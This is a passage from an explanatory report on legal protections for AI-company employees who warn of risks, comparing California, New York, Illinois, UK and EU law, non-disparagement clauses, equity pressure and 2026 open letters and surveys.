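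New York's general law is already broad, so the loss is smaller than it looks. Section 740 of the Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) protects an employee who reasonably believes that a practice breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths, applies whether or not the employee works on safety, and covers former employees and individual contractors. New York's old law can be better than California's new one for a researcher worried about a legal but dangerous system.

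Illinois also has a general law that already covers disclosures of substantial and specific dangers even when no law is broken, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*. The new AI act adds protections modeled on California's, with the same 50-person threshold. An Illinois employee who fears harm to 40 people would therefore use the general law.

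Outside the United States, workers who report legal but dangerous activity have somewhat wider protection. To be protected in Britain, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to even one person's health or safety. The danger does not have to be illegal.

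The danger must already exist or be "likely", which is a difficulty for warnings about AI. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a future breach of a legal duty, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. A researcher who believes a system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster might fail that test. She could argue that exposing the public to that risk endangers people now. A tribunal might accept this, but the argument would be new, and she would be risking her career on it.

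The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects reports about breaches of certain EU laws. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extended that protection to breaches of its own rules from 2 August 2026. The directive does not protect a report of danger unless the report also concerns a breach. However, the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models, so conduct that is legal in California may break the law in Europe. Those duties apply to models that a company supplies on the European market, but it is less clear whether they cover models it uses only internally.

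### Who may receive a report

Most of these laws list the people an employee may report to, and she can lose protection if she tells anyone else. Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. A San Francisco researcher who told a senator's aide about a catastrophic risk that involved no violation of law could not be sure SB 53 would protect her.

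New York's law expressly protects reports to Congress and its staff, state legislators, courts, regulators and the police. But before going to any of them, an employee must usually try in good faith to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She may skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, she reasonably expects the company to conceal evidence, or her supervisor already knows and will not act. California has no such requirement.

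A private safety organisation such as METR is on neither list, so SB 53 would not have protected Korbak's conversations with it as reports to an authority, even if they concerned a catastrophic risk. SB 53 could have covered his warnings to his own managers, who are listed, if California law governed his contract and the warnings met the threshold. He would then have had to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway.

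A large developer must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to the company's officers and directors, except any officer accused in the report. These duties are stricter than OpenAI's policy, under which the board's safety committee sees a report only if someone passes it on. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. If she reported an honest but poorly supported fear, and the company identified her and retaliated, she might have no claim under SB 53. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

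The new Illinois AI act amends the state's general whistleblower law to ban retaliation against an employee who discloses, in good faith, any violation of the act. The neighbouring paragraphs on ordinary violations name a recipient, such as a government agency or a supervisor, but the new paragraph does not. The difference may matter because, read literally, the new paragraph would protect an employee who reported a violation to a newspaper. A company would probably argue that the legislature meant the usual recipients. The paragraph is not yet in force, so no court has ruled on this.

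British law protects a worker most readily when she reports a concern to her employer. To be protected when she goes to a designated regulator, she must also reasonably believe that her information is substantially true and falls within that regulator's responsibilities. Britain has no regulator with general responsibility for AI, so a researcher would have to present her concern as a matter for one that covers, say, workplace safety or personal data.

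She can go to the press only if she meets further conditions in section 43G of the Employment Rights Act. She must reasonably believe that what she discloses is substantially true, she must not act for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable. One of three things must also be true: she has already told her employer or a designated regulator, she reasonably expects retaliation if she does, or no suitable regulator exists and she reasonably fears that her employer would destroy or conceal evidence. Section 43H drops this last requirement if the failure is "exceptionally serious". A credible risk of mass death would surely be serious enough, but a tribunal could still find it unreasonable to tell a newspaper if a confidential report would have worked.

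The EU directive also allows public disclosure as a last resort, under the conditions that OpenAI's European appendix describes. The authorities usually have three months to respond to a report, or six in difficult cases, so a company could release a model before they respond. An employee who reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public can disclose it publicly without waiting. Since November 2025, staff have also been able to report anonymously to the EU's AI Office through a dedicated online tool.

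### Three cases

Suppose the researcher's company says publicly that its new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but she has seen test results showing that it can. She sends the results to a regulator and tells no one outside government.

In California, she is in a strong position. The statement appears to break SB 53, so section 1102.5 should protect her even if she is not a covered employee, and she can send the results to the attorney general. In New York, she would usually have to raise the matter with a supervisor first. In Illinois, the state AI act's ban on false safety statements will apply from January 2027. In Britain, she could probably argue that the results show a danger to health, but she would need to find the right regulator. In the EU, she could go to the AI Office if she reasonably believed the statement concealed a breach of the AI Act.

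Now suppose she learns that the company is training a model in a way that makes it much harder to control, and she describes the training to a newspaper. The company has followed its framework, told the authorities everything it is required to and made no false statements.

None of the American laws described here clearly protects her. SB 53 and New York's section 740 could protect her if she took the same facts to an official, though in California she would have to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. The new paragraph in Illinois does not help her because the company has broken no rule. A British researcher would have a real chance of protection if she had told the company first and it had done nothing, but she would also have to meet the conditions for going public and show that the danger was likely. In the EU, she would need reasonable grounds to believe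 that the training broke EU law. The newspaper would face much less legal risk than she would because it never signed her confidentiality agreement.

In the last case, the employee has left the company and posts, "The company is reckless," without revealing anything about its systems. If she never signed a non-disparagement clause, or the company has released her from it, she doesn't need a whistleblower law to protect her for saying this.

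If the clause still binds her, whistleblower law will rarely help. In all five places, that law covers information about a violation or danger, and her post contains none. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the English Court of Appeal held that a disclosure must contain enough specific facts to tend to show wrongdoing. Adding that three safety tests had failed would make her post look more like a protected disclosure, but it would also break her confidentiality agreement unless a law protected her. In the United States, she might instead argue that the clause was illegal under *McLaren Macomb*, if she had not been a supervisor and the ruling still stood.

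| | False safety statement, told to a regulator | Legal but dangerous training, told to a newspaper | "Reckless", with no facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Protected | Not protected | Depends on the contract |
| New York | Protected, usually after she tells a supervisor | Not protected | Depends on the contract |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Protected | Not protected | Depends on the contract |
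| United Kingdom | Probably protected, if she chooses the right regulator | Possibly protected, under strict conditions | Depends on the contract |
| European Union | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | Protected only if she reasonably suspects a breach and meets the conditions for going public | Depends on the contract and national law |

A researcher's protection normally depends on which jurisdiction's law governs her employment. A researcher in London does not gain California's protection just because her employer is headquartered there, and one who moves from New York to San Francisco may lose protection for certain warnings even if she keeps the same job.

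### What Congress may change

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 and tried to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

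The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. It would protect them if they reported security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law in developing or using AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. This last category could include legal conduct, and it would not require that 50 people be at risk. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses under a Republican president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

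Congress could also weaken the protection that employees already have. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws that his administration considered onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, a power lawyers call pre-emption. In June 2026, two House members published a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

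*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have left general laws in place on matters such as privacy and civil rights. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors, said the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. Section 1102.5 in California and section 740 in New York would probably have survived because they apply to all employers, but SB 53's protections for reports about catastrophic risk might not have.

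Even the surviving laws could have become less useful. Section 1102.5 protects reports about illegal conduct, and SB 53 makes a false safety statement or a skipped test illegal. If Congress had suspended those rules without replacing them, an employee could still have reported violations, but fewer acts would have counted as violations. A federal law with equivalent duties would have avoided this, because section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law. New York's protection would have been affected less, since it does not depend on a violation.

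The latest version of the proposal is less of a threat to state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a related bill from July 2026, to override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. The state laws stand until Congress or a court acts.

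### Why a right to sue may not reassure

If the company dismissed the researcher, she would lose her $1.8 million of unvested equity that day. A court could compensate her only after she won her case. To win under SB 53, she would have to show that she was a covered employee, that she had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophic risk, and that her report contributed to the dismissal.

Suppose a dismissed employee thinks she has an 80% chance of being a covered employee, a 60% chance of meeting the standard for catastrophic risk, and a 75% chance of winning the argument about why the company dismissed her. If these chances are independent, she has a 36% chance of winning the case. Even if winning restored the full $1.8 million she lost, her expected recovery would be $648,000, leaving an expected loss of about $1.15 million.

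She would do better if she had reported a breach of SB 53, because section 1102.5 would protect her whether or not she was a covered employee. If she had a 90% chance of showing reasonable cause and again a 75% chance on the reason for dismissal, her chance of winning would be 67.5%, and her expected loss would fall to $585,000. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a clear legal rule helps an employee, and how she could still lose even if she would probably win each argument.

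Under SB 53, once a dismissed employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This high standard would help someone whose employer blamed a breach of confidentiality. New York's law has no such rule, and a company can defend itself there by showing that it acted on other grounds.

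In California, the researcher can also ask a court for a temporary order against the retaliation before the trial. The court must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. In Britain, a dismissed employee can ask a tribunal within seven days to continue her contract and pay until the full hearing, but she must show that she is likely to win. Neither remedy can make managers trust her or invite her back to the meetings where she learned about the danger.

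The threat of a lawsuit may also deter a company from retaliating. Its lawyers will know that dismissing a safety researcher a week after she wrote to the attorney general would look terrible in court. But California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer that makes a false safety statement. The researcher's forfeited equity alone would be worth 180 times the maximum retaliation fine to the company, so most of the deterrence would have to come from damages, legal fees and bad publicity.

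Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law also cannot be confident that anyone will act on the report. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has not broken the law, and that no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks. A researcher could follow every rule, lose her job, win her case three years later and find that the company had released the model anyway. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish annual summaries of the reports from covered employees, which should at least show whether people use the new right.

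She can reduce some of the uncertainty by consulting a lawyer before she speaks. A 2016 federal law lets her disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or a government official if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the training she fears is legal, she has no violation to report, so she would have to be careful about what she showed even her own lawyer.

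## Whether these terms keep staff silent

A former employee who never criticises the company she left may be obeying a clause or protecting her equity. She may also admire the company, want another job in the industry or dislike public arguments. Her silence doesn't show an outsider which reason applies. Looking at what people do when a contract changes can help show whether its terms kept them silent. OpenAI's memo of 23 May 2024 came close to such a test because it released most of the company's former staff at once from a lifelong ban on criticism.

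### After OpenAI lifted its ban

Few of the hundreds of people under the ban spoke out that summer, which suggests it had not been the main thing keeping them quiet. Seven former OpenAI employees signed the Right to Warn letter twelve days after the memo, but two withheld their names and a third, Kokotajlo, had never accepted the ban.

This suggests the clause was not the only restraint, but it doesn't show that the clause had no effect. Confidentiality agreements still applied, and many former employees still held equity that they could sell only when OpenAI arranged a sale. Someone who wanted to criticise the company when she left in 2021 might also have lost interest by 2024.

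Within days of the memo, members of LessWrong, the forum that Habryka runs, tried to find out who was still bound. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* included an incomplete list of former staff, an estimate that more than 500 people might have signed the exit agreement, and an invitation for anyone free of it to say so. Only five people had publicly reported a release. According to a footnote, a total of seven people, including Kokotajlo, had said the terms did not apply to them.

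The idea came from "warrant canaries". An American company that receives a secret government demand for customer data often cannot legally disclose it, so some companies stated on their websites that they had never received one, and could delete the statement if that changed. In the forum version, other people's answers make a person's silence more conspicuous, as when two former colleagues say they are free to speak and a third says nothing.

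The list of people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them from non-disparagement agreements is hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how many of the others are still bound. Suppose 500 people signed. If OpenAI released 480 of them and one in 96 of those said so publicly, the list would show five releases. It would also show five if OpenAI released only 250 and one in 50 said so. Of the 495 silent people, 20 (about 4%) would still be bound in the first case and 250 (about half) in the second.

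People who had been bound by these agreements had several reasons not to answer. Schlatter had thought he needed OpenAI's permission even to mention his release. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, suggested that some people worried about remaining legal ambiguity or were still deciding what to say. He thought most did not want to get involved in a controversy and were not inclined to criticise OpenAI anyway.

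In its emails, OpenAI also told some people that it did not intend to enforce the whole agreement, but told others only that it was releasing them from particular promises. One recipient, Beth Barnes of METR, was unsure of her email's legal status because her original agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides.

AIWI has since stated the figure of 500 with more certainty than the forum post it cited, writing in 2026 that OpenAI's exit practices had "bound over 500 former OpenAI employees for life". The post counted people who seemed to have left OpenAI and inferred from the pressure on them that most had signed.

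### The dispute over policy and evaluation staff

An earlier version of the post counted at least 12 former OpenAI employees working on AI policy and six on safety evaluations. Some held senior positions at the American and British AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The post argued that people could hardly evaluate or regulate AI companies while legally bound not to criticise one of them. Three people asked to be removed from the list of senior figures because they had never signed a non-disparagement agreement, but most of the others did not reply publicly.

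Some readers suspected that OpenAI had released its less important critics but not the others. A commenter on another forum post, *OpenAI Fallout*, wrote that many prominent safety people might never have received the email, and that those still under contract could not say so.

Piper replied under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had released people widely. She had spoken to about six former employees before the memo. All of them later told her OpenAI had released them, and many others had since confirmed the same. The exceptions she knew of were people with mutual clauses, and some who had signed before 2019 and had to email the company to ask.

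Piper's evidence is better than the list's. If OpenAI had released only half of the signers at random, the chance that all six of her contacts were among them would be about 1.6%. If it had released 90%, the chance would be 53%, so her evidence doesn't rule out that OpenAI kept a smaller group bound. People who talk to reporters are also not a random sample of signers. But Piper thought that someone still bound would probably have contacted her anonymously, and that OpenAI would have gained little by breaking a public promise.

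Hilton thought that people who lead policy or evaluation work already avoid criticising particular companies because they don't want to seem partisan, and that the clause therefore constrained them less than the post implied. The post's authors also took the promise not to interfere with OpenAI's business relationships to forbid anything that might make the company less valuable, which could include a good deal of regulation. Hilton thought it forbade only poaching those relationships, and the authors conceded that he might be right.

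Hilton's argument explains why an official would not call OpenAI reckless. It explains less well why she would not say whether she was bound by a non-disparagement agreement, since that would disclose a possible conflict of interest without taking a side on OpenAI's conduct. She may have needed her own employer's permission to post, or not known about the list. Still, one post's author reasonably found her silence more surprising than that of ordinary former staff.

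The commenters also disagreed about what would prove that the clause had influenced someone. One proposed a demanding standard. A person in a position of trust must have said something bland about OpenAI, and it must later emerge that she knew something bad and withheld it because of the non-disparagement clause rather than ordinary confidentiality. Almost no case could meet this standard, since only she would know which obligation had kept her silent. That makes it a poor way to estimate how common the problem was, though it is a reasonable standard for accusing an individual of a breach of trust.

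### Other reasons to say nothing

Barnes, who had signed the exit release, gave the most useful first-hand account. She wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before and was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that the company could take it back. She thought the agreement probably had some effect on her, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her promises so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. She had assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism.

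A non-disparagement clause can therefore restrain a conscientious person even if she expects no lawsuit and owns no shares. Releasing her from the clause would free her to speak, whereas a promise not to cancel any equity she had would leave her bound by it.

Barnes nevertheless thought that many researchers, including her, had felt unable to share their criticisms of AI companies beyond a small circle. She thought three other causes mattered more than the non-disparagement clause. The first was confidentiality agreements. The second was companies' informal power, since they can collaborate less on research or make life harder for a critic's colleagues. The third was that many researchers want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. This is one person's experience, and she may have noticed informal pressure more than most because METR depends on AI companies for access.

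One informal pressure is the risk to a person's career. AIWI describes the case of Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at the carmaker Tesla. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but remained unemployed. Of the six named whistleblowers whose cases AIWI published, three founded organisations and one still worked for the company he had criticised. An AI researcher with rare skills would probably find work more easily than Krupski did, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, and several of them might hesitate to hire a known critic.

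Immigration status can matter more than money. A dismissed employee on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled foreign workers, usually has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her status, or leave the country. An employee with a family in San Francisco might be more willing to lose $1.8 million in unvested equity than to risk having to leave. The number of safety staff on H-1B visas is not public.

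Other employees stay quiet out of loyalty to their colleagues, or because they hope to change the company from inside. An employee who persuades her managers to delay a launch may do more good than one who writes an article about it, but the public will never hear what she did. Many also agree with their employer, since people who think a company is reckless are less likely to join it. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* suggests that others recognise a problem and still do not act, which it attributes to workplace culture. The researchers still plan to test their findings on a larger group of engineers.

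Nathan Labenz's case shows how someone may behave without most of these pressures. Labenz, who now hosts a podcast on AI, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and thought the company's safety testing was inadequate. He took his concerns to the board, and OpenAI dismissed him from the testing programme. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, he said his position had been relatively easy because his income did not depend on OpenAI and he held little or no equity. But he might have spoken up even if he had held substantial equity.

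### Research on NDAs and what employees say

Economists have better data on ordinary workers. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. They use "NDA" more broadly than a lawyer would, to include non-disparagement clauses. They analyzed millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers anonymously.

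If NDAs had been suppressing complaints, reviews should have become more negative after the laws took effect, especially in industries where NDAs are common. Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the research institute where Sojourner works, reports that this happened. The average rating fell by about 6%, or roughly a fifth of a star for a company that had scored 3.5 out of 5. The fall was concentrated among companies that already had low ratings.

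Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. If 50 of every 1,000 reviews mentioned it before, about 62 would afterwards. Employees wrote about 8% more under "Cons" but no more under "Pros", so they probably hadn't just started writing longer reviews. They also became less likely to hide details of their identity. An earlier version of the paper by Sockin and colleagues, from 2022, also reported an increase in work-related complaints to federal agencies.

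This is good evidence that such agreements keep some true and unflattering information from the public. But the laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, as Sockin and colleagues note in a working-paper version, so part of the effect may come from that. Publicity may explain another part. Hostead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, point out that the media and activists drew attention to NDAs when states passed these laws, which may have made employees think speaking to journalists had become less risky. They cite an estimate that an NDA binds about 57% of American employees.

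The effect would probably differ in size at AI companies. Glassdoor reviewers are anonymous and usually describe their boss, their pay or how the company treats staff. A safety researcher who wants the public to take her seriously may have to give her name, and her evidence is often technical and confidential. The laws also concerned unlawful conduct, whereas a dangerous way of training a model may be legal. AI staff have far more equity at stake than most Glassdoor reviewers, so they might gain more from a change in the law, or the equity alone might still keep them silent.

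Employers may also behave differently once their staff can talk. In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that after states limited NDAs, workplace safety and other conditions improved and companies filled vacancies faster. Similarly, if an AI company knows that an employee could reveal a skipped test, it may run the test. The employee would then have no omission to reveal, so a count of public warnings would miss this benefit.

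### What AI company staff have told surveys

AIWI surveyed employees of the leading AI companies in 2025, and its founder, Karl Koch, described the early results to The Cognitive Revolution. Of the respondents, 55% did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have, and more than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious risk, and none was confident that a government would understand a report and act on it.

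Koch gave no number of respondents or response rate when he presented these figures. If only 20 people had answered, 55% would be 11 people, and the true share among all staff could easily be between a third and three-quarters. AIWI also recruited partly through its own network, so worried employees may be overrepresented. On the question about support organisations, this recruitment may instead make staff look better informed than they are, since people a whistleblowing charity can reach should be more likely than their colleagues to have heard of such organisations.

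Despite these weaknesses, the answers add an explanation for silence that is unrelated to contracts or equity. An employee who can't tell whether a strange test result is dangerous, and doesn't know whom to ask, may say nothing even if she is legally free to speak and financially secure. One respondent feared turning a minor issue into a major crisis. Training and a trusted expert to consult would help such an employee more than removing a non-disparagement clause.

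In 2026, AIWI and Coventry University prepared a second survey, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It takes five minutes, with an optional ten-minute extension, and covers barriers to speaking up and how staff judge their concerns. To keep out impostors, AIWI asks questions that only an insider could answer. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI has promised a report but says it will not compare companies. This should encourage honest answers but will make it hard to tell whether staff under stricter contracts are more afraid.

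### The letters and resignations of 2026

On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch and eventually 1,386.

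No contract or share grant stopped the employees who signed the open letter from saying publicly that their industry might have to slow down, so AI company staff can speak about risk in at least some cases. But the signatories were agreeing with their bosses, not criticising them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces OpenAI's endorsement.

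A call for the whole industry to slow down also does little harm to any one company, because if all of them slow down together, none falls behind the others. Axios notes that the signatories acknowledged that no company was in a position to slow down alone. An employee who says that her own company skipped a test, by contrast, harms only that company.

Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch of Google signed the statement in July, while DeepMind's ban on criticism still applied to them. The statement did not criticise Google, and a Google vice president also signed it. Liguori and Kirsch did criticise Google's military contracts in the press in October, after resigning. Achiam of OpenAI also signed the statement, although he had opposed the Right to Warn letter's request to protect public disclosures.

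The anonymous signatures are harder to explain. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on its first day and counted 267 anonymous signatories, almost a quarter of the total. Six of the thirteen people behind the Right to Warn letter were also anonymous. If that many people hid their names on a statement their own leaders had signed, more might hide them, or not sign at all, on a statement about a leader's mistake. But some may have feared online abuse or the government's reaction more than their employer's.

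The copied list also shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Google has fewer signatories than Anthropic despite having far more employees, but this may not be because of DeepMind's ban on criticism. Most Google staff do not work on advanced AI, and Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about it. The list also does not record how many people disagreed with the statement, had not heard of it or were afraid to sign.

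Another letter from 2026 came closer to challenging the signatories' own employers. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff called for limits on military AI while both companies were reportedly negotiating for work on terms Anthropic had refused. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that the signatories accused government officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that a rival would give in. They mostly criticized the government, but they were also opposing a deal their employers might soon sign.

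Most people who criticised their own company by name in 2026 had already left it. Researchers resigned publicly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One of them, Coxon, gave up equity that was about to vest. Some people did criticise their company while still employed there, as Korbak did at OpenAI.

The pattern of staff speaking publicly when they resign could mean that people wait until they can no longer lose their jobs. It could equally well mean that people who think their company is doing something wrong tend to resign, while those who stay mostly approve of it. The number of public resignations also doesn't show how many employees are worried. Ten could come from an industry with 20 worried employees or one with 2,000.

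AIWI identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists. In one, insiders revealed that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations from months to days. AIWI compares these with its six cases in which insiders were named, which spanned many years, and concludes that anonymous reporting is far outpacing public disclosure. The comparison is weak because AIWI chose both sets from more than 70 cases it had reviewed. But the 16 cases show that confidential facts reach the public despite the contracts, and that the people who reveal them often think it unsafe to be identified.

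### How to separate contracts from equity

To measure the effects of non-disparagement clauses and equity separately, a researcher would need to compare people who signed different terms but hold similar equity, and people who signed the same terms but have different amounts at stake. She would count how many in each group publicly criticised their own employer, excluding calls for industry-wide action. Changes in company policy have created a few comparisons that come close.

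| Groups to compare | What differs | What stays roughly the same |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind staff in Britain who leave with and without the lifetime ban | The ban on criticism | The employer, and Google shares they can sell |
| Former Anthropic staff before and after the lock-up ends | Whether they can sell all their shares | The clause, if any, and the confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI staff who left with and without equity, before and after May 2024 | Whether OpenAI had threatened vested equity | The ban on criticism, which OpenAI lifted for most of both groups |

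The OpenAI comparison is the most informative because the company used non-disparagement agreements before it granted equity. Schlatter, an employee in 2017, had no equity to lose. The release lifted the ban on disparagement for everyone it covered, but for later staff it also removed the threat of losing equity.

Suppose 1% of each group criticised OpenAI in the year before the release. In the following year, suppose 3% of those without equity and 6% of those with equity did so. Lifting the ban would account for a rise of two percentage points in both groups, and the further three points among those with equity would be an estimate of the threat's added effect. The estimate would be rough, because the later group also knew more about recent models and OpenAI did not reliably email people who had left before 2019.

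All three comparisons involve few people. If 4 of 200 employees with a clause criticised their company and 8 of 200 without one did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. To distinguish an effect from chance, a researcher would have to combine data from several companies or follow people for years. She would also need to know what each person had signed and what equity they held, which the companies have not published.

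An experiment would avoid some of these problems. AIWI could describe a failed safety test to several hundred AI company employees and ask whether they would speak publicly about it. It could randomly assign them to imagine that they had signed a non-disparagement clause, held $3 million in shares they could not yet sell, both, or neither. As in the experiment on stock options and fraud, people might not do what they say they would. But the answers would show whether the clause or the equity discouraged them more, and questions about visas and career plans would help explain why some would stay silent with neither.
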